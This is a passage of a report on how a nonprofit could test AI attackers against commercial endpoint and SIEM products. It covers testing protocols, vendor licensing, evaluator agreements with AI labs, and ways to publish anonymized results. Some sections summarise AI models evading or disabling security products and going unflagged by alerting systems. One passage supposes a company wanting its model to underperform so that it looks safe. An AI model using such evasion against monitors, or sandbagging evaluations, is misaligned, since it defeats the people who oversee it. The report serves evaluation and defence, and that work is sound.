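AMTSO, the industry association that NSS Labs sued, publishes a protocol for fair testing, the *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions*. The terms described here are from version 1.2 (2019); AMTSO now checks tests against version 1.3. Any vendor in a test can become a "participant" at no extra charge. A participant must disclose any material difference between the tested product and the one its customers use. In return, it may check how the tester configured its product and publish comments on its results. The tester can still include vendors that decline, but they may comment only on why they declined.

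The table compares the protocol with the two testers' practices. SE Labs' policy on settings comes from its published methodology for endpoint tests (SE Labs, 2020).

| | AMTSO protocol, version 1.2 | AV-Comparatives, 2025 | SE Labs, third quarter of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | At least five business days | Vendors don't learn the exact timing or the attacks | Public test plan with dates |
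| Configuration | Participants may check it | Vendors' engineers help set it | Default settings, but business vendors may recommend changes |
| Results before publication | Tester decides whether to share them, and may limit this to paying clients | Vendors get details of missed attacks | Review stage 11 days before the planned publication date |
| Who pays | Tester may charge an entry fee, but must disclose its funding | Not stated in the report | No charge for the test; SE Labs sells related services |
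| Withdrawal | Only if the test plan allows it | Vendors that fail may stay anonymous | Only for a reason that SE Labs accepts |

AMTSO counts only Monday to Thursday as business days, so five business days take just over a week. During the test, vendors may not change a product specifically to influence the result, but they may release ordinary updates. So the protocol probably wouldn't stop a vendor from releasing new detection rules during the nonprofit's ten-day test.

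Vendors have no right under the protocol to dispute a result or to get a retest, although AMTSO recognizes that a dispute may lead to a retest. A tester can offer disputes for free, charge for them or not offer them. If a tester limits access to disputes and only some vendors use them, it has to say so clearly next to the scores.

#### How often testers and vendors use the protocol

AMTSO tries to track all significant tests and marks the ones run under its protocol, but it doesn't seem to publish what share they make up. Well-known tests can fall outside the protocol. For example, AMTSO's page for the previous year's AV-Comparatives test, *Endpoint Prevention & Response (EPR) Test 2024* (2024), has no compliance entry. The pass rate for AMTSO's check would not be very informative either, because a tester can withdraw at any time.

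There is better data on how many vendors become participants. Across seven tests, vendors chose participant status in 15 of 105 cases, or 14%. AMTSO's *SE Labs Q1 2025 Endpoint Protection* (2025) lists 1 participant among 13 vendors, its *Virus Bulletin VB100 2025 Test Series* lists 4 among 33, its *AppEsteem UwS Handling Certification 2025 (series)* (2025) lists 3 among 25, and its *AV-Test MacOS Consumer Test Series 2025* lists 3 among 11. The British company MRG Effitas ran the other three tests. Vendors that did not become participants may still have dealt with the tester informally.

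Vendors rarely comment on results either. AMTSO (2025) invited 13 vendors to comment on a May 2025 test by the Polish tester AVLab, and ten on the July edition. Only Gen Digital, which owns Avast, replied both times, and it raised no problems.

AMTSO also seems lenient about when testers notify vendors. SE Labs started its first-quarter 2025 test on January 17, but AMTSO dates the notice January 21. AMTSO's *SE Labs Q2 2025 Endpoint Protection* (2025) dates the notice for the next quarter's test two days after the start. AV-Test's Mac series started on January 1, and its notice is dated March 18. AMTSO's checklist requires testers to send out the plan before they start, but AMTSO confirmed SE Labs' first-quarter test and at least two rounds of AV-Test's series as compliant. Vendors may have received earlier notices that these pages don't record. For instance, AMTSO opened comments on the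 AV-Test series on January 8, long before the listed notice.

### Deals between AI companies and security vendors

#### CyberSOCEval

*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models can work out what malware did and draw conclusions from reports about attackers, which are two parts of a security analyst's job. Ten of the paper's 23 authors worked for Meta and 13 for CrowdStrike.

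The team ran public malware samples in CrowdStrike's Falcon Sandbox, which records what a program does in an isolated environment. Meta's Llama models drafted questions about the recordings, and security experts checked all 609. A second set of questions, about attackers, drew on reports from CrowdStrike and three US government sources. The tested models answered 23% to 34% of the malware questions correctly, and 43% to 53% of the attacker questions when the reports were provided as images.

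The evidence came from CrowdStrike's product, but nobody tested whether the product would have caught the malware. One group of samples consisted of programs that disable endpoint products, which is very close to what the nonprofit wants to study. CrowdStrike put a lot of staff time into a project that could expose weaknesses in language models but not in Falcon.

Deason and colleagues mention no payment or contract terms when they describe how they built the CyberSOCEval benchmark. They released it as open source, with real output from CrowdStrike's sandbox. CrowdStrike's standard terms restrict customers from displaying its product's output, so the nonprofit can cite CyberSOCEval as a case where the company allowed more than those terms do.

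#### Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic gave a group of companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to make generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Microsoft, Google, Cisco and Broadcom among the launch partners. More than 40 other organizations got access. The partners were to use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems and, as far as they could, share what they learned with one another.

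Anthropic disclosed more about terms than Deason and colleagues did. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits, which, split evenly, would come to about $2 million per organization, or roughly 24 times the nonprofit's budget. After the credits, the price would be $25 per million tokens (small pieces of text) of input and $125 per million of output. Anthropic also promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned and on any fixed vulnerabilities it could disclose.

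The announcement doesn't mention any test of whether a partner's security product could detect the model. A vendor may have used Mythos to look for bugs in its own product, but this wouldn't measure whether the product detects intruders. CrowdStrike's *Anthropic Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), published the same day, tells customers that the company evaluated the model's security implications. It gives no detection rate and promotes four CrowdStrike offerings.

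Vendors therefore got early access and publicity without risking a bad score. Anthropic could have asked for permission to publish detection results in exchange. A laboratory with a restricted model could still ask for this, but it would have less leverage now because on October 6, 2026, Anthropic opened a wider program, with three levels of access, that qualifying security professionals can apply to.

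#### Government testers

The public accounts of AISI's Zero Energy test don't describe any help from a vendor. AISI might have bought the range's endpoint protection as an ordinary customer, or got it from a cooperative vendor that didn't want to be named. No public account seems to describe a vendor supplying products for tests by AISI's US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, either. The nonprofit could ask both bodies what terms they accepted. A vendor that had already agreed to terms with a government might find it awkward to refuse the nonprofit similar ones.

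### Whether vendor involvement makes tests fairer

Vendors say they need to be involved because testers misconfigure their products, as NSS Labs did with Falcon. Critics reply that vendors use their involvement to influence the results.

The vendors are mostly right about configuration. AMTSO's protocol treats results from a misconfigured product as unfair, and requires testers to contact the vendor about an obvious anomaly, such as detection falling from 90% to zero in a month. Contacting the vendor takes the tester little effort and might have saved NSS from retracting its results.

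But a vendor that controls the settings can also make its product perform better in a test than it would for most customers. For the AV-Comparatives test, CrowdStrike set everything to "Extra Aggressive", used early versions of its software and switched on identity protection, which its Falcon Enterprise bundle doesn't include. A hospital with that bundle and ordinary settings might get a much lower detection rate.

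Aggressive settings usually produce more false alarms, so a tester can discourage them by also measuring false alarms. AV-Comparatives tested each product with harmless files, websites and administrators' tools. CrowdStrike's product raised none, so its settings seem reasonable for a company with staff to manage them. A product from "Vendor B", an unnamed company, raised false alarms in four or five of these checks and received a heavy penalty.

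The nonprofit could run 25 of its 50 copies with the vendor's preferred settings and 25 with the defaults. It would lose some precision, but it could tell readers how much of the protection depends on having an expert set up the product.

The critics have a stronger case about which results get published. In MRG Effitas' test for the second quarter of 2025, Trend Micro objected to the choice of product and asked to leave after the dispute period had ended. MRG Effitas agreed to drop it from the report, and AMTSO (2025) confirmed that the test complied with the protocol. AMTSO's *MRG Effitas Q1 2025 360 Degree Assessment and Certification* (2025) had included Trend Micro, but *MRG Effitas Q3 2025 360 Degree Assessment and Certification* (2025) and *MRG Effitas Q2 2026 360 Degree Assessment and Certification* (2026) did not.

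Trend Micro may have had a good reason to withdraw, since a test of the wrong product would mislead buyers. MRG Effitas also had an opt-out policy, and AMTSO disclosed what had happened. Even so, late withdrawals can badly distort a comparison. If three products had detection rates of 90%, 76% and 40%, dropping the worst would raise the average from 69% to 83%. Virus Bulletin's *VB100 Procedures* has a better rule, which bars vendors from withdrawing a product once the tester has accepted it.

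Anonymity also keeps buyers from learning which products failed. The two products that failed AV-Comparatives' 2025 test appear only as Vendor A and Vendor B, with scores of 89.7% and 91.7% against a pass mark of 92%. Including their scores keeps the averages accurate, but customers who bought either product can't tell that it failed. The nonprofit wants to tell hospitals and banks which products work, so it would give up much of its purpose by agreeing to anonymity.

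There is less evidence that vendors can change the scores themselves. *Sample quality for the Malware Protection Test* reports that vendors disputed 38 decisions in one malware test and AV-Comparatives accepted 25 of the objections, but this did not affect any awards. Vendors sometimes insist that an obviously malicious file is harmless, and AV-Comparatives says it rejects those claims.

The money still gives testers a reason to grade generously. A vendor with a poor result is unlikely to pay SE Labs for the right to advertise it, so SE Labs earns more when more products do well. AMTSO's protocol lets testers reserve previews and disputes for paying clients. Vendors had a large part in writing the protocol, and ten of the 15 people in the working group for version 1.2 came from security vendors, including CrowdStrike, Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks.

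But the nonprofit could follow version 1.2 without giving any vendor control over its results. It would have to publish a plan, give notice, disclose its funding, and let participants check their settings and comment. It could still refuse to let vendors withdraw or see results early. AMTSO promises to publicly defend compliant tests against accusations of improper behavior, which could help a small organization facing a large vendor. The protocol doesn't override a vendor's license, though, and it was written for anti-malware products, so a SIEM might not qualify.

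### Companies that sell both AI models and security products

Microsoft and Google both develop AI models and sell security products, so either could supply both the attacker and the defender in the same test. The company wants its security product to catch the attacker, but it may also want its model to seem highly capable, or to perform weakly enough to look safe to release. Its staff could favor either side, even without meaning to.

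A more practical problem is that Google could run an unreleased Gemini model against its own SIEM for months and write rules for the model's typical behavior. This would be good security work and would benefit Google's customers. But a test that used only Gemini as the attacker would then overstate how well the SIEM handles other models, and rival vendors couldn't prepare in the same way.

The nonprofit can check for this by testing two models against two products. Suppose Google's SIEM detects 90% of Gemini's attacks and 60% of those by another company's model, while a rival SIEM detects 75% and 70%. Gemini's detection rate is then 30 percentage points higher than the other model's with Google's SIEM, but only 5 points higher with the rival. The 25-point difference may come from Google's experience with its own model. Even with 200 attempts, 50 for each pairing, the 95% confidence interval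 for that difference would run from about 1 to 49 points, so the nonprofit could detect only a very large advantage.

A company with both businesses may also see a competitor's secrets. If the nonprofit tested an unreleased OpenAI model against a Google SIEM in Google's cloud, one of OpenAI's main rivals would have a record of the model's attacks on its servers. Hosting the model can create the same problem. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to Glasswing participants through Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as its own service. If an assessor ran the model on one of those clouds and tested it against the same company's security product, both the attacker and the defender would be on that company's systems. Cloud contracts normally limit what the host may do with customers' data, but the laboratory would still have to trust its rival to keep the two businesses apart.

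Microsoft has some influence over the testers too. AV-Comparatives tests Microsoft's Defender and also advertises that Microsoft has accredited it for a testing program. This doesn't show that AV-Comparatives favors Microsoft, but a tester might be reluctant to anger a company whose recognition it uses to attract business. The nonprofit would be in a similar position if it accepted free cloud computing from Microsoft or Google while testing that company's products. To avoid this, it could take the computing from a company with no product in the test, or pay for it and disclose the price.

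## Negotiating a research license or cooperation agreement

The nonprofit should first send a vendor a description of its test and discuss license prices later. It then has to find the clauses that block the test, reach someone who can waive them, get a signed amendment, and settle the publication terms before anyone sees a result.

### From test plan to signed amendment

The description should fit on a page and specify the product edition and settings, the size of the range, the dates, what the AI attacker may do, what counts as a detection, and what the nonprofit will publish. If the description is only "AI red teaming", the vendor could later argue that it never agreed to malware or to attempts to disable its product.

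Next, the nonprofit should list every license clause the test would breach and the change each one needs. If CrowdStrike waived only its publication ban, the nonprofit would breach several other clauses as soon as the first attack began.

The salesperson who answers the first email usually can't change any of this and has little reason to try, since the order is for one month. Endpoint vendors that enter public tests have staff who manage those tests and will understand the request. The head of threat research may be an even better sponsor because that team would use the attack logs. The nonprofit should ask early who can sign an amendment for the company named in the license. The legal department won't prioritize a $40,000 order, so the nonprofit should probably allow at least three months.

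The amendment should say what each side gives. US and English courts generally enforce a promise only if the other side gave something in return, so a letter that permits publication as a favor may be hard to rely on. The researcher can solve this by paying a fee or promising to share attack logs with the vendor.

The nonprofit has to agree on publication terms with the vendor before the first attack attempt, because the vendor can watch alerts arrive in its own cloud. A vendor that trusts its product might agree in advance to the publication of any result, but not after seeing a bad one. The nonprofit's one-day trial to measure log volume would also give the vendor a preview, so it should wait until the agreement is signed.

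### Which kind of agreement to ask for

**Written consent under the standard license** is the quickest route. It suits a license like Trellix's, which already provides for permission to publish. But the consent covers only publication, so this route works only if the test breaches no other clause. The nonprofit should also ask the vendor to make the consent irrevocable.

A research license can deal with every blocking clause in one document, but it takes longer and needs a lawyer. At an illustrative $400 an hour, 30 hours of legal work would cost $12,000, or about 14% of the nonprofit's $82,980 budget. That cost is worthwhile for a test that breaches as many clauses as this one.

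A donated product saves the license fee, but the standard terms still apply unless the vendor changes them. Vendors often give away "not for resale" copies that customers may use only for demonstrations or internal trials. The nonprofit would also have to tell readers about the gift. It should negotiate the research license first, then ask the vendor to donate the product under that license.

**A consortium** puts several vendors on the same terms, so none of them is singled out. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) used a similar arrangement with AI companies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote private reports for Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It also wrote the public report, but the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose. Security vendors would be slower to organize, and the most cautious one might set the terms for everyone.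 The nonprofit should negotiate with each vendor separately, because vendors that agreed among themselves to restrict publication could face the kind of antitrust claim NSS Labs made.

A **Cooperative Research and Development Agreement** (CRADA) is a contract between a US federal laboratory and an outside partner. The laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities but can't pay the partner. The nonprofit and a vendor can't sign one without a federal laboratory to lead the work. CRADA law lets the government withhold some of the resulting commercial information from the public for up to five years, so a CRADA for this test would need a clause requiring publication of the detection rates.

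Separate research licenses with nearly identical wording work best for one nonprofit testing two or three products. A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) makes more sense for a government institute that plans to repeat the test for years.

### How NIST gets vendors to contribute products

The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, part of the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has been persuading competing vendors to put their products in one laboratory since 2012. The center picks a security problem, builds working solutions from commercial products, and publishes instructions that other organizations can follow.

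NIST recruits vendors for a project through a notice in the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal. The notice describes the problem and the types of product the project needs. Interested companies send a letter of interest saying what they would contribute, and NIST considers the letters first come, first served. The companies it accepts sign a consortium cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA).

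The vendors contribute products, and engineers who help install them, connect them to the other companies' products and train NIST's staff. NIST provides the laboratory and its own experts. Twenty-four companies, including Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and Trellix, took part in a project on zero trust, an approach to security that checks every request, even those from inside the network. NIST published the project's final guide in 2025 with 19 example systems.

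Each vendor keeps ownership of its product. NIST releases drafts of its guides for public comment and publishes the final versions for free, and US copyright law doesn't protect the parts that federal employees write. The general CRADA rules let the partner get a license to inventions that federal staff make under the agreement, and let the government use the partner's inventions without paying.

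The guides name the products but state that naming them does not imply that NIST recommends them or that they are the best available. Vendors can therefore say that they took part, but not that NIST endorsed them.

This model lacks one important thing the nonprofit needs, the right to publish a bad score. The center shows that products can work together but doesn't rank them or publish how many attacks each one missed, so a vendor risks very little by joining. The nonprofit can copy the open invitation, the equal terms and the endorsement notice, but it will have to negotiate the right to publish itself.

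### What AI laboratories have agreed to

Evaluators have recently negotiated with AI labs over how to publish criticism of a lab that controls the evidence. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it would give a team from METR employee-like access, and that METR would publish its own risk assessments. Anthropic can't veto the findings. It can require redactions in predefined categories of sensitive information, but it decides what falls into them, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

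The Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) describes three levels of agreement between Anthropic and its assessors. Assessors at the lowest level need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the second level don't, and they may also publish their opinion on whether a redaction was justified. METR is at the third level, which has similar publication rights but much wider access, and it may also disclose what access it actually received.

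#### How the redactions worked

Two METR publications show that formal rights don't reliably predict how much readers will see. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

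The second was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

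The difference probably arises because Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed a report that Anthropic had already written, while the later assessment drew on benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal training data. For that assessment, Anthropic could redact "any non-public information", which is broader than the predefined categories it announced in October. METR had started the work in August, so this case doesn't show how well the narrower terms protect an assessor.

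METR still told readers things that Anthropic's public report had not. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives one example. Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

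METR could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers still had to take METR's word for much of the analysis, but they could tell which parts.

#### OpenAI's terms

On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first assessors. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

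Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of its agreement. Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI sees its report first and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can say whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It will give the full report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and can take disputes to that committee. OpenAI pays for computing but doesn't pay Transluce.

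Under the terms Apollo negotiated, OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable" (statement quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain these conditions "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the deal.

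Safety researchers told NPR that the program falls far short of what OpenAI had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz praised the choice of assessors but made a similar complaint, because OpenAI's chief executive had pledged employee-level access.

#### What carries over to security vendors

The nonprofit has one negotiating advantage over METR and Transluce, which need a laboratory's secrets to do their work. It runs its own attacks and counts the alerts, so it should concede less. A vendor can reasonably protect its unpublished detection rules, but it has less claim to protect the number of attacks its product missed, because the nonprofit produced that figure itself.

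Apollo's limit on redacting unfavorable findings and METR's right to disclose redactions would both fit a security test. Apollo's rule about employees could also be useful. If a vendor's engineer explains on a call why the product missed an attack, the nonprofit could ask for written confirmation before publishing the explanation.

A ban on reporting unreleased features would closely resemble Transluce's restriction on internal models. The nonprofit can agree to such a ban, but it should then test only the version customers can buy. Otherwise the vendor could supply an early version and use the restriction to block the results.

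The nonprofit and the vendor can name an outside expert in advance to settle disputes over what falls into a redaction category. The nonprofit should not let the vendor decide this, as Anthropic can, because the vendor could broaden a narrow category by calling a list of missed attacks "detection logic". Most security vendors have nothing like the OpenAI Foundation's committee, so the expert would also have to be the one who reads the full report.

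If the attacker is an unreleased model, its developer may want to review the report too. Both reviews should run during the same 30 days, and neither company should see the other's confidential material.

### What to accept and what to refuse

The opening positions in this table are guesses based on vendors' standard terms and their dealings with product testers. A vendor that wants the attack logs may start closer to the middle column.

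| Term | Vendor's likely opening position | Acceptable compromise | Term that defeats the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Vendor decides after seeing the results | Nonprofit decides, and prints the vendor's reply | Vendor can veto the report |
| Review period | 90 days, which the vendor can extend | 30 days, after which the nonprofit may publish | No fixed end |
| Factual correction | Vendor rewrites disputed passages | Nonprofit corrects errors the vendor can document | Vendor decides what counts as an error |
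| Redaction | Anything the vendor calls confidential | A short list of categories, with an outside expert to settle disputes | Vendor can remove detection rates or missed attacks |
| Configuration | Vendor's engineers control the settings throughout | Vendor checks the settings, which then stay fixed and appear in the report | Changes during the test, or secret settings |
| Retests | Repeat on request, and replace the old result | One retest for a documented fault, with both results published | Retests until the vendor is satisfied |
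| Telemetry and model confidentiality | Vendor may use all telemetry | Vendor uses it only to run the product, and gets selected attack logs after publication | Vendor can write new rules from the attacks during the test |
| Deletion | Nonprofit deletes its data when the license ends | Vendor deletes its telemetry after publication, and the nonprofit keeps its evidence for two years | Nonprofit deletes its evidence before publishing |
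| Liability | No limit on what the nonprofit could owe | The same cap for both sides | Nonprofit pays for sales lost after a bad result |
| Termination | At any time, ending all rights | Only to stop serious harm, with finished attempts still publishable | Ending the license also ends the right to publish |
| Assessor's name | Free use in advertising | Vendor quotes the whole result and claims no endorsement | Vendor can quote only the favorable parts |

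The nonprofit can be flexible about the length of the review period, as long as it has a fixed limit. A ten-day test, two weeks of analysis and a 30-day review take 54 days. With a 90-day review and a 30-day retest, the total is 144 days, and by then attackers may no longer choose the AI model in the report. It would be reasonable to accept a 45-day review in exchange for a better redaction clause.

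Retests deserve more caution because their effect on results is easy to overlook. If a product detects 76% of attacks and the vendor may run the 50-attempt test three times and publish only the best score, chance alone would raise the published rate to about 81% on average.

The vendor may be unable to freeze the whole product for the test. It can freeze the software on the 2,000 machines and the settings in the console, but it may not be able to freeze detection rules in a cloud service that all its customers share. The nonprofit can accept this if the vendor promises not to make changes aimed at the test and lists the dates of the changes it does make.

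Vendors will also worry that the nonprofit might pass their secrets to rivals whose products it tests. To address this, Anthropic had METR keep the team working inside Anthropic separate from METR's other staff, as 春夏冬 reported. A small nonprofit may not have enough people for that, but it can limit each vendor's material to named staff.

### A sample term sheet

The nonprofit could send this term sheet with its test description. A lawyer would need to turn it into a contract and adapt it to the vendor's license.

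1. **Test.** From March 1 to 10, 2027, the Nonprofit will run up to 50 copies of an isolated 40-host network with the Product installed. AI models may attack these hosts, run malicious code on them, and try to evade or disable the Product there. The Nonprofit will block attacks on the Vendor's cloud service.
2. **People.** The Nonprofit's contractor and the AI model's developer may take part as Annex A describes.
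3. **Fixed version.** The Product's edition, software version and settings will stay as listed in Annex B. The Vendor will check the setup before the test and will make no change aimed at it. The Vendor will give the Nonprofit a dated list of any changes to shared cloud services.
4. **Publication.** The Nonprofit may publish its methods and results and name the Product. The Vendor may not veto or delay publication.
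5. **Review.** The Vendor will receive the draft 30 days before publication. The Nonprofit will correct documented errors and print a reply of up to 500 words.
6. **Redaction.** The Vendor may require the Nonprofit to remove only passwords, unpublished detection rules and technical details of unfixed flaws in the Product. It may not remove detection rates or descriptions of missed attacks. The expert named in Annex C will settle disputes within the review period. The Nonprofit may say what kind of information it removed and how this affects its conclusions.
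7. **Retest.** If a documented fault affected the results, either side may request one retest. The Nonprofit will publish both results.
8. **Data.** The Vendor will use test telemetry only to run the Product, and will delete it within 30 days of publication. The Nonprofit will then give the Vendor logs of the missed attacks, leaving out the model developer's confidential information. The Nonprofit may keep its own evidence.
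9. **Price and liability.** The Vendor will charge for at most 2,000 devices, however often the Nonprofit rebuilds them. Each side's liability is capped at $50,000. Publication under this agreement breaches no duty to the Vendor.
10. **Suspension.** The Vendor may suspend the Product only to prevent serious harm to its service, and will first call the Nonprofit's emergency contact. Clauses 4 to 6 will continue to apply to finished attempts.
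11. **Names.** Neither side will claim the other's endorsement. The Vendor may advertise the result if it gives the full detection rate, the test date and a link to the report.
12. **Priority.** This agreement overrides the documents listed in Annex D and any online terms that anyone accepts before or after signature.

In return, the nonprofit gives the vendor the logs described in clause 8, but only after publication, so the vendor can't use them to prepare for a retest.

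### If the vendor refuses

The nonprofit should first ask which clause caused the refusal. A legal department may reject the whole document because of the liability cap, or because nobody explained that the malware would stay inside an isolated network. A smaller test might also be easier to approve. The vendor could agree to ten copies of the range first and decide about the other 40 later, provided the publication terms cover both stages.

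If the vendor still insists on a term from the last column, the nonprofit should drop the product and spend the money testing one whose license permits the work, or an open-source one such as Wazuh. Some vendors may reconsider after they see a competitor in a published report.

If a vendor declines to take part, the nonprofit can tell readers about both the invitation and the refusal. But vendors often ask for a confidentiality agreement before they discuss anything, and a broad one would cover the refusal, so the agreement should exclude the invitation and the vendor's answer. The nonprofit also shouldn't suggest that a refusal means the product is weak, since the vendor may just dislike the terms.

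A hospital that already uses the product may be able to help. It could test the product for its own security decisions if the vendor permits the use of malware, though it would probably have to keep the results private. It could also ask for a right to independent testing when it renews its contract. A vendor has much more to lose by refusing a hospital group with 20,000 computers than by refusing a nonprofit that wants 2,000 licenses for a month.

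If the nonprofit has already bought the product and can't get permission to name it, it may still be able to publish something useful without the name, though it would have to check the license first.

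## Reporting results when the contract limits disclosure

A nonprofit that can't publish a result like "Falcon caught 38 of 50 attacks" can still report its test in other ways. Each leaves out something readers would need to check the result, and most still require some permission from the vendor.

| Option | What readers can check | What readers can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Name the product, with consent | Whether the version and settings match their own | Results for products whose vendors refused |
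| Repeat the test on an openly licensed product | The attacks, the range and the scoring, by running them | How any commercial product performs |
| Delay publication | Everything in the final report, once it appears | Whether the product has changed since the test |
| Replace names with letters | How far the products differ | Which product to buy, or whether the tester set it up properly |
| Pool products into one average | How the products perform as a group | Differences between them |
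| Report only the AI model's success | How the model compares with others on the same range | Whether any defense noticed it |
| Share privately with a government or vendor | That the sharing took place, if the nonprofit says so | The result, and whether anyone acted on it |

### What published studies disclose

Academics tested named commercial products before AI models could run the attacks. In *An Empirical Assessment of Endpoint Security Systems Against Advanced Persistent Threats*, Karantzas and Patsakis (2021) ran four scripted attacks against each of 28 endpoint products. Each attack started with a malicious file that an employee might open after a phishing email. More than half of the 112 attacks succeeded, mostly without an alert. The paper names every product and describes most of the settings, often with screenshots, but it gives few version numbers.

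Several vendors contacted the researchers or helped with further tests, and the results changed. In the first version of the paper, F-Secure's product missed all four attacks. Working with F-Secure, the researchers found that they had tested only its prevention product, not its separate EDR product. For the new test, F-Secure set its detection database back to an earlier date so that recent rules wouldn't help. The EDR product detected three of the four attacks, though one alert took five hours in the first run and 25 minutes in the second. If the paper had used the name "Product L", F-Secure might never have recognized its product, and the error might not have been corrected.

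Microsoft's retests show why a report should keep the old score beside the new one. Defender for Endpoint originally missed one attack completely. An updated version blocked it, but the attack succeeded again after the researchers changed some recognizable details and kept the same technique. Karantzas and Patsakis printed all three sets of results and highlighted the ones that vendors had acknowledged. They recorded their own revisions less carefully. The text gives the number of EDR products as eleven in one place and fourteen in another, while the results table lists 23. They probably added products after writing the earlier passages, and a dated list of changes would have made this clear.

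Among recent studies of AI attackers, *BypassGym* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) discloses the most. The team asked five inexpensive AI models to write programs that would keep running on a Windows machine protected by one of six endpoint products, and the models succeeded in 71 of 90 runs. The paper names all six products with their exact version numbers and reports that the team told every vendor about the results. Neither this study nor the 2021 one states whether the vendors' licenses allowed publication.

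Yuan and colleagues don't list the products' settings, which makes some results hard to interpret. Before the main test, they ran three standard attack programs, unmodified, against each product to check the setup. The products stopped 15 of these 18 attempts, but Trend Micro's let two of its three through. Readers can't tell whether the product or its settings were weak.

Even exact product names can mislead. All 15 runs against "Windows Defender" succeeded, but in this study the name means the antivirus program that comes with Windows. Readers could think the result applies to Defender for Endpoint, the EDR product that Microsoft sells to businesses. The numbers also aren't detection rates, because Yuan and colleagues ignored alerts. A product that raised an alert but let the program run scored the same as one that detected nothing.

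Other studies disclose less. *Hiding in the AI Traffic* (2025) names Defender for Endpoint and describes it as fully enabled, but another team would need the version and policy settings to repeat the test. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested AI attackers against AI defenders and names the company that supplied some of its test networks, but those scenarios were "undisclosed, non-public", so outsiders can't rerun them.

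In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), AI agents and human professionals attacked a university's live network. The IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would otherwise have stopped. Readers would learn little from the security product's name, because the outcome depended on which warnings the staff overruled.

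AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which AI models attacked a copy of AISI's own research platform. A "basic commercial alerting system" flagged none of the autonomous agents' activity, while a more advanced system flagged some of it. AISI names neither product. It uses the same defenses on its live platform, so it had good reason not to reveal them to attackers.

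### How readers identify an unnamed product

In a 2005 mailing-list message, *Re: Benchmark*, the PostgreSQL developer Tom Lane recalled a benchmark in which the company Great Bridge compared PostgreSQL with "Commercial Database A" and "Commercial Database B". Staff could say off the record that these were Oracle and SQL Server, but not which was which.

If an anonymized result could belong to only two products, a reader who guesses will be right half the time. If both products score badly, the reader doesn't need to guess. An assessor who says it tested "the three best-selling endpoint products" has the same problem, because a reader can look up the list and apply the worst score to all three.

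Small details can also identify a product:

- **Screenshots.** Regular users recognize a vendor's console from its layout, even with the logo covered.
- **Alert names.** Vendors name threats in their own formats, and a search for the exact wording often leads to the vendor's website.
- **Attack logs.** The AI attacker in *Hiding in the AI Traffic* identified the security product from the names of programs running on the machine. Anyone who reads an unedited log can do the same.
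- **Version numbers.** An exact build number is as easy to search for as an alert name.
- **Prices.** If the nonprofit reports paying $39,980 to cover 2,000 devices for a month, a reader can work out a price of $19.99 each, which is the list price of Falcon Enterprise.
- **Descriptions.** AISI says that its advanced system combines a sensor on each host with scanning of the cloud environment that needs no installed software. Only some products do both.

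Public bodies have an extra difficulty, because they often have to publish what they buy.

An anonymous report may breach the contract even if nobody guesses the product's name, because an unnamed score may still count as performance data. The nonprofit therefore needs permission to publish one. A vendor that grants permission will probably ask the nonprofit to promise to keep the name secret, and a careless screenshot could break that promise.

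Before publishing, the nonprofit should ask a few engineers who use these products at work to read the draft and try to identify each one. If they can identify a product, the nonprofit should remove the details that revealed it. It should also randomly assign the letters that stand for the products, since following the alphabetical order of their names would give readers another clue.

An assessor can disguise results so heavily that they become useless. A comment on Brent Ozar's article quotes a benchmark author who stayed out of trouble by converting his results into invented units that nobody could compare. The nonprofit faces a similar tradeoff in describing how "Product A" was configured, because detailed settings make the product easier to identify, but omitting them makes it harder for readers to spot a mistake like NSS Labs'.

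### When only some vendors consent

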